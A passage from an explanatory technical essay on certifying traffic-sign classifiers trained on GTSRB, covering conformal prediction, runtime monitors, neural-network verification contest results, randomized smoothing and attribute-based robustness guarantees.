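The guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. Boursinos and Koutsoukos appear to have divided GTSRB by image rather than by track, so many test images probably show the same physical signs as the training images. If so, their results are good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, but weak evidence that it works on new signs.

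*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that when the assumption fails, coverage on medical images can drop below the target. This happened when the images changed and also when only the mix of classes changed. A car that leaves a motorway for a town meets a different mix of signs, so the classifier's coverage could change even if the lighting stays the same. If developers know the new mix, they can reweight the calibration images to match it.

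Coverage is also an average over all images. "Speed limit 20" makes up only 0.5% of the GTSRB test images, so a method with 99% coverage could leave out the right label for every one of them. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups, and that coverage in use can fall below the target when calibration data are scarce. Calibrating each class separately would address the subgroup problem, but it would make the shortage of calibration data worse for rare signs.

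Small deliberate changes to an image break the assumption too. *COLEP* (2024) combines conformal prediction with 28 rules about the shape, border colour and content of 12 GTSRB signs to make the prediction sets more robust to such attacks. Its tests use a coverage target of 90%, which allows one set in ten to lack the right label.

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels intended to contain the correct one, while an uncertainty wrapper estimates the chance that a single answer is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and found the wrapper more reliable at estimating that chance. For sets of labels, a combination of the two methods worked best, partly because its coverage (how often the set contains the correct label) varied less from one situation to another.

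### Can the monitor fail where the classifier fails?

All of these monitors also depend on data. The wrapper's error limits, SafeML's curve, the stored activation patterns and the conformal scores all come from labelled images, usually from the same dataset as the classifier's training images. If that dataset has no night images, nobody has measured how the monitor behaves at night.

The objection is strongest for monitors that use the classifier's own features, because those features may not separate a decorative board from a direction sign. The 2025 survey lists similar weaknesses in other detectors. One performs poorly on unknown classes that look like known ones, and another is trained on examples of unfamiliar images and depends on their quality and variety.

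Joint failures of the classifier and the monitor can be dangerous. In the invented example, the monitor reduced the error rate to 0.11% by catching 80% of the errors. Suppose that at night the classifier misreads 40% of signs and the monitor catches only half of these errors. The car would then act on a wrong answer for one sign in five, even though both parts had passed their daytime tests.

Still, a monitor has an easier task than the classifier. It only has to detect that a picture is too dark and blurred to trust, while the classifier has to work out whether the sign shows 30 or 80. In the test with unfamiliar blur, SafeML caught all eight bad batches, which is modest evidence that this can work. A monitor is also less likely to fail at the same time as the classifier if it uses different information. Glare that hides a sign from the camera doesn't affect a GPS receiver, and a clock can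 show that it is night.

Measuring how many errors a monitor catches is also hard, because only the classifier's errors count as trials. If a monitor catches 43 of 54 independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 67% to 88%. Errors on the same sign are not independent, so the real range is wider. For example, a monitor might catch all or none of the winning committee's errors on the overexposed priority-road sign. A more accurate classifier also leaves fewer errors to test the monitor on, which is why Farhad and colleagues had to remove a class.

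Developers can produce more errors by simulating rain or blur, but the monitor may then do well only on the problems they chose to simulate. A stricter test uses conditions left out of the monitor's development entirely. If developers calibrate it on rain and fog, they should test it on snow, low sun and foreign signs, and count the missed errors separately for each.

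## Proving that an answer will not change

Test scores and monitors both depend on samples of images. A proof can cover every image in a region at once, including those that no test happens to pick. The usual property to prove is *local robustness*, another name for deterministic stability: no change up to a given size alters the label. For a classifier f, an image x and a radius r, it requires that

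f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

A *certified radius* is a distance from an image within which the classifier's answer has been proved not to change. Its meaning depends on whether that distance is measured in the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm.

There are too many possible images to check one by one. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image can only stay the same or move up or down by one brightness step, there are about 10^1466 possible images. A *verifier*, a program that searches for proofs that an answer will not change, therefore works with the network's formulas.

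### Passing a range of inputs through a network

A toy network shows how this works. It has one input x and one hidden layer with two neurons, and it outputs the lead of "speed limit 30" over "speed limit 80":

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x + 1)

lead = 0.5 − 2h₁ + h₂

The answer is 30 if the lead is positive and 80 if it is negative. The original picture has x = 0, which gives a lead of 1.5. We want to prove that the answer stays 30 for every x from −1 to 1.

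The simplest method works out a range for each neuron in turn. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest lead that these ranges allow is 0.5 − 2 × 1 + 0 = −1.5, which is negative, so the method can't prove that the answer will not change. But no input produces that value, because h₁ is 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ is 0 only at x = −1. The method treats the two ranges as independent, although both neurons depend on the same x.

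A better approximation keeps x in the formulas. Between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is exactly x + 1. Therefore

lead ≥ 0.5 − 2 × (x + 1)/2 + (x + 1) = 0.5

The lead is always positive, which completes the proof.

An exact method splits the problem into cases. For x below 0, h₁ is off and the lead is 1.5 + x. For x above 0, h₁ is on and the lead is 1.5 − x. The lead never falls below 0.5 in the range. If we widen the range to −2 to 2, the lead drops to −0.5 at x = 2, so the method finds an input that the network classifies as 80. With enough time, an exact method always finds a proof or a counterexample. An approximate method may find neither, and its failure to find a proof doesn't mean the property is false.

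The number of cases an exact proof must check can double with each neuron that could be on or off, so 50 such neurons can produce more than 10^15 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best current verifiers compute straight-line bounds on graphics processors and split a case only where the bounds are too loose, a combination called *branch and bound*.

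### Attempts on German traffic signs

Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu applied verification to GTSRB early on, in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They made the search finite by choosing a family of small manipulations and dividing the region around an image into steps. Their program searched that region exhaustively, working through the network layer by layer. They published examples of slightly altered GTSRB signs that the network misread, including a stop sign. A search that finds no misreading rules one out only for the chosen manipulations, and extending that result to the images between the steps requires further assumptions.

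In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) could name only one verification study on GTSRB. That study used parts of the dataset and small networks without convolutional layers. Accurate sign classifiers are harder to verify because they usually need convolutional layers, which add many more weights.

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) turned three *binarized* networks into a set of problems for VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers. In a binarized network, most weights and the values passed between layers are either −1 or +1. This shrinks the largest network the two researchers trained from 6,932 to 226 kibibytes, which suits cheap, low-power hardware in cars.

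| Input size | Accuracy on GTSRB | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 96.45% | 1.78 million |
| 48 × 48 | 95.28% | 0.91 million |
| 30 × 30 | 81.54% | 1.01 million |

Only the first network beats the organisers' linear baseline from 2011. For each network, Postovan and Erașcu picked three random test images and five radii in the maximum norm: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. This gave 45 problems, each with a time limit of eight minutes. The radii are evidently brightness steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so even the largest lets each value change by only 6% of the scale.

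In the 2023 contest, four of the seven tools answered some of these problems, but they also returned a few answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The next table shows the results for 2025 and 2026. The 2025 results come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. No tool outside the table solved any of the problems in either year.

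| Contest | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Nobody proved any of the cases, mainly because most of the properties were false. In 2025, 36 of the 45 problems had a radius of 3 or more, so at least 7 of the 43 counterexamples must belong to the nine problems with a radius of 1. This means that for at least seven of those nine pictures, a network gave a wrong answer after each value changed by no more than one brightness step. One or two of the pictures may have been misread even before the change, especially by the network with 81.54% accuracy. A counterexample may also use fractional brightness values, which would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file.

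Binarized networks are also hard to verify. Suppose a neuron's input could be anything from −0.01 to 0.01. An ordinary neuron passes on an equally small uncertainty, but a binarized one may output either −1 or +1. After a few layers, the bounds on the neurons' outputs can be too wide to be useful.

These results cover only three unusual networks and nine pictures a year, so they don't show that sign classifiers are impossible to verify. Ladner and colleagues also report results for a network with 3.6 million weights that sorts photographs into 200 classes. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of 200 problems and found counterexamples for 38. The network's developers had used one of the bounding methods during training, which makes proofs easier to find. The radii may differ, so the comparison is rough, but a large network with many classes can clearly sometimes be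 verified.

#### Can a proof be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The 2025 contest included 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so all 50 properties were false. NeuralSAT still reported proofs for 12 of them, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18.

Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that changed a network's answer on one kind of hardware but not on another. A proof may therefore not hold on the chip in a car if the network's highest score is only barely above the next highest.

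In the main part of the 2026 contest, the organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. They counted none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want every verifier to eventually output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. A developer would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

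### Randomized smoothing

Another way to get a guarantee is to change the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter replaced a network's single answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
2. Let the network classify each copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
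3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label, for example with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, the vote's answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

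Ford and colleagues used this formula for a flat decision boundary to estimate margins. It gives only an estimate for the original network, because the network's boundary may be curved. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that a flat boundary is the worst case for the vote. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the noisy copies, the one with a flat boundary loses its majority after the smallest shift of the image.

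The proof needs no information about the network's layers or weights, so it works for networks that are far too large for branch and bound. In the researchers' ImageNet tests, the vote was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

The guarantee holds only with the chosen confidence, because it depends on a sample. The number of copies also limits the radius. The table shows the largest radius the method can certify at σ = 0.25 with 99.9% confidence. The method reaches this radius only if all the copies get the same label.

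| Noisy copies | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |
| 10 million | 99.99993% | 1.21 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to 10 million enlarges the radius by only about a quarter. More noise would enlarge it faster, but it also hides the digits on the sign. The network then has to train on noisy images, and it usually becomes less accurate.

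#### Is random sampling too inefficient?

Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise is inefficient in high dimensions, because the noise so rarely reveals a nearby boundary.

That is a good argument against using noise to search for failures, but smoothing can certify an answer without finding any. For example, a picture with 3,072 values might lie 0.1 from a flat boundary. Noise with σ = 0.018 has a typical length of 1, ten times that distance, but practically never moves the picture across the boundary. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified radius is 3.8 × 0.018, or about 0.07. This certificate is valid and covers more than two thirds of the true distance, even though the sample contains no failures.

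With σ = 0.25, about 34% of the copies cross the boundary, and 100,000 copies are enough to certify a radius of about 0.097. The result would be the same for a picture with 150,528 values, because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ in any number of dimensions. The number of copies needed grows very quickly with the ratio of the radius to σ. Certifying a radius of six times σ would take about seven billion copies, whatever the dimension.

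The objection is still a useful warning that the certificate covers only the vote. Suppose the original network misreads a tiny pocket of images at a distance of 0.01 from a photo of a stop sign. Hardly any noisy copies of the photo land in the pocket, so the vote is still "stop" and its certificate is correct. But an attacker can fool the original network by moving the image into the pocket. A car that uses the original network because it is faster gets no protection from the certificate.

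Speed is an obstacle. At 10,000 classifications a second, classifying 100,000 copies takes ten seconds, and by then the car has passed the sign. A vote over 100 copies takes a hundredth of a second, but it can certify a radius of at most 0.38 at this noise level. Developers can calculate larger radii in advance for test images, but not for the pictures the car will take.

#### Faint changes to large pictures

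The guarantee is weaker when changes are measured in the maximum norm. If an attacker may change each of n values by up to ε, the Euclidean norm of the change can reach ε√n. A guarantee within a Euclidean radius R therefore implies a guarantee only within a maximum-norm radius of R/√n.

For R = 0.58, the certificate covers a change of about 0.0105 in every value at 32 × 32 pixels, or 2.7 brightness steps. At 128 × 128 pixels it covers 0.7 of a step, so it doesn't cover a change of one step in every value. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), by Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi, proves that the maximum-norm radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a very broad class of noise distributions, so switching to another distribution in that class can't avoid the problem.

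This comparison keeps the noise level fixed, though. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels shrinks a 128 × 128 picture to 32 × 32 and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. A classifier can therefore tolerate noise with σ = 1 on the larger picture as well as it tolerates σ = 0.25 on the smaller one. The larger picture's Euclidean radius is then four times as large, which brings its maximum-norm radius back to 2.7 steps.

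### Guarantees based on colour, shape, symbol and text

A guarantee can also be based on how many of a sign's attributes, such as its colour and shape, are recognised wrongly, rather than on how much the pixels change. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied classifiers that first recognise these attributes and then work out the class from them. Their new version also accepts a slightly wrong set of attributes, as long as it is close enough to that of one class.

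The idea resembles a code that corrects typing errors. Let d be the smallest number of attributes in which any two classes differ. The number of wrong attributes that the classifier can correct is

radius = (d − 1)/2, rounded down

If every two classes differ in at least three attributes, a description with one error is still closer to the right class than to any other, so the radius is 1. If two classes differ in only one attribute, a single error can turn one into the other, and the radius is 0.

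For the full GTSRB dataset, the radius within which an answer is proven not to change is 0. There is therefore no guarantee against one of the most dangerous confusions, between "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80", which have the same colours and shape and differ only in the number.

Chen and Zhao reached a radius of 1 by using a subset of GTSRB in which any two classes differ in at least three of four attributes. The 30 and 80 speed limit signs have the same colour and shape, so they differ in at most two attributes and cannot be separate classes in this subset. The classifier's 99.49% accuracy on unaltered images is for this easier task.

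Even there, the new version resisted attacks on a single attribute only about as well as the older one. The guarantee assumes that the attack affects only one attribute, but changing the pixels to disguise one attribute also caused errors in the others. In the subset, for example, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so the network may use the shape to recognise the colour. Adversarial training reduced this spillover and made both versions more robust.

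Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the radius by adding new attributes or counting existing ones more than once. Repeating the text attribute three times would make the 30 and 80 signs differ in three places. But if one network supplies all three copies, a misread number will be wrong in all of them. Votes over several frames fail in a similar way when the frames share the same glare. New attributes would help more if the classifier could recognise them independently, but the two signs differ only in their number.

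### What the proofs cover

Certified radii are small compared with many ordinary changes to a picture. The table compares several changes to a 32 × 32 colour image with the certified radius of 0.58 from the smoothing example. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Euclidean norm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 0.01 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1.73 | No |
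| Turn the 3 of a "30" sign into an 8 | about 4.4 | No |
| Darken every value by 0.25 | 13.9 | No |

The classifier may handle the uncovered changes correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence either way. A much larger radius would not always be better. If a picture of a 30 sign had a certified radius of 5, the region would include pictures that show an 80, and the classifier would be certain to misread them as a 30.

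Fog, snow and large stickers change an image by far more than 0.58, so they need a different kind of proof. One option is to describe the change with a few numbers and prove that the label stays the same for all values of those numbers within a range. Kaulen and colleagues report results for two contest problems of this type. In one, a second network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier checks every slanted picture that this network can produce within a limited range. α,β-CROWN proved 65 of the 72 cases and found counterexamples for the other seven.

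The other problem concerns movements of a camera in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. In principle, the same approach could cover fog or low sun on traffic signs. The proof would depend on how realistic the simulation was, and it would cover only the conditions that somebody had thought to simulate.

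Local robustness also does not show that the label is correct. A verifier could prove that a GTSRB classifier gives the German "no stopping" sign, which has no class in the benchmark, the same wrong label throughout a large region. It could prove the same for a stop sign that the classifier gets wrong because stop signs were mislabelled in its training data. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label is certified to a given radius.

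A certificate calculated for a picture the car has just taken can be useful even if somebody has tampered with the picture. Suppose the altered picture has a certified radius of 0.58 and the attacker changed it by less than that. The original picture then lies within that radius of the altered one, so it would have received the same label, although that label may be wrong.

Certificates calculated in advance apply only to the images the developers chose. Even if a verifier proved a radius of 0.58 for all 12,630 GTSRB test images, the proofs would cover only small regions around pictures of 421 signs. A picture of a new sign on another road would almost certainly be outside all of those regions. To estimate how often the classifier would read new signs correctly and robustly, a developer would still have to treat the test images as a sample, with the same uncertainty as for ordinary accuracy.
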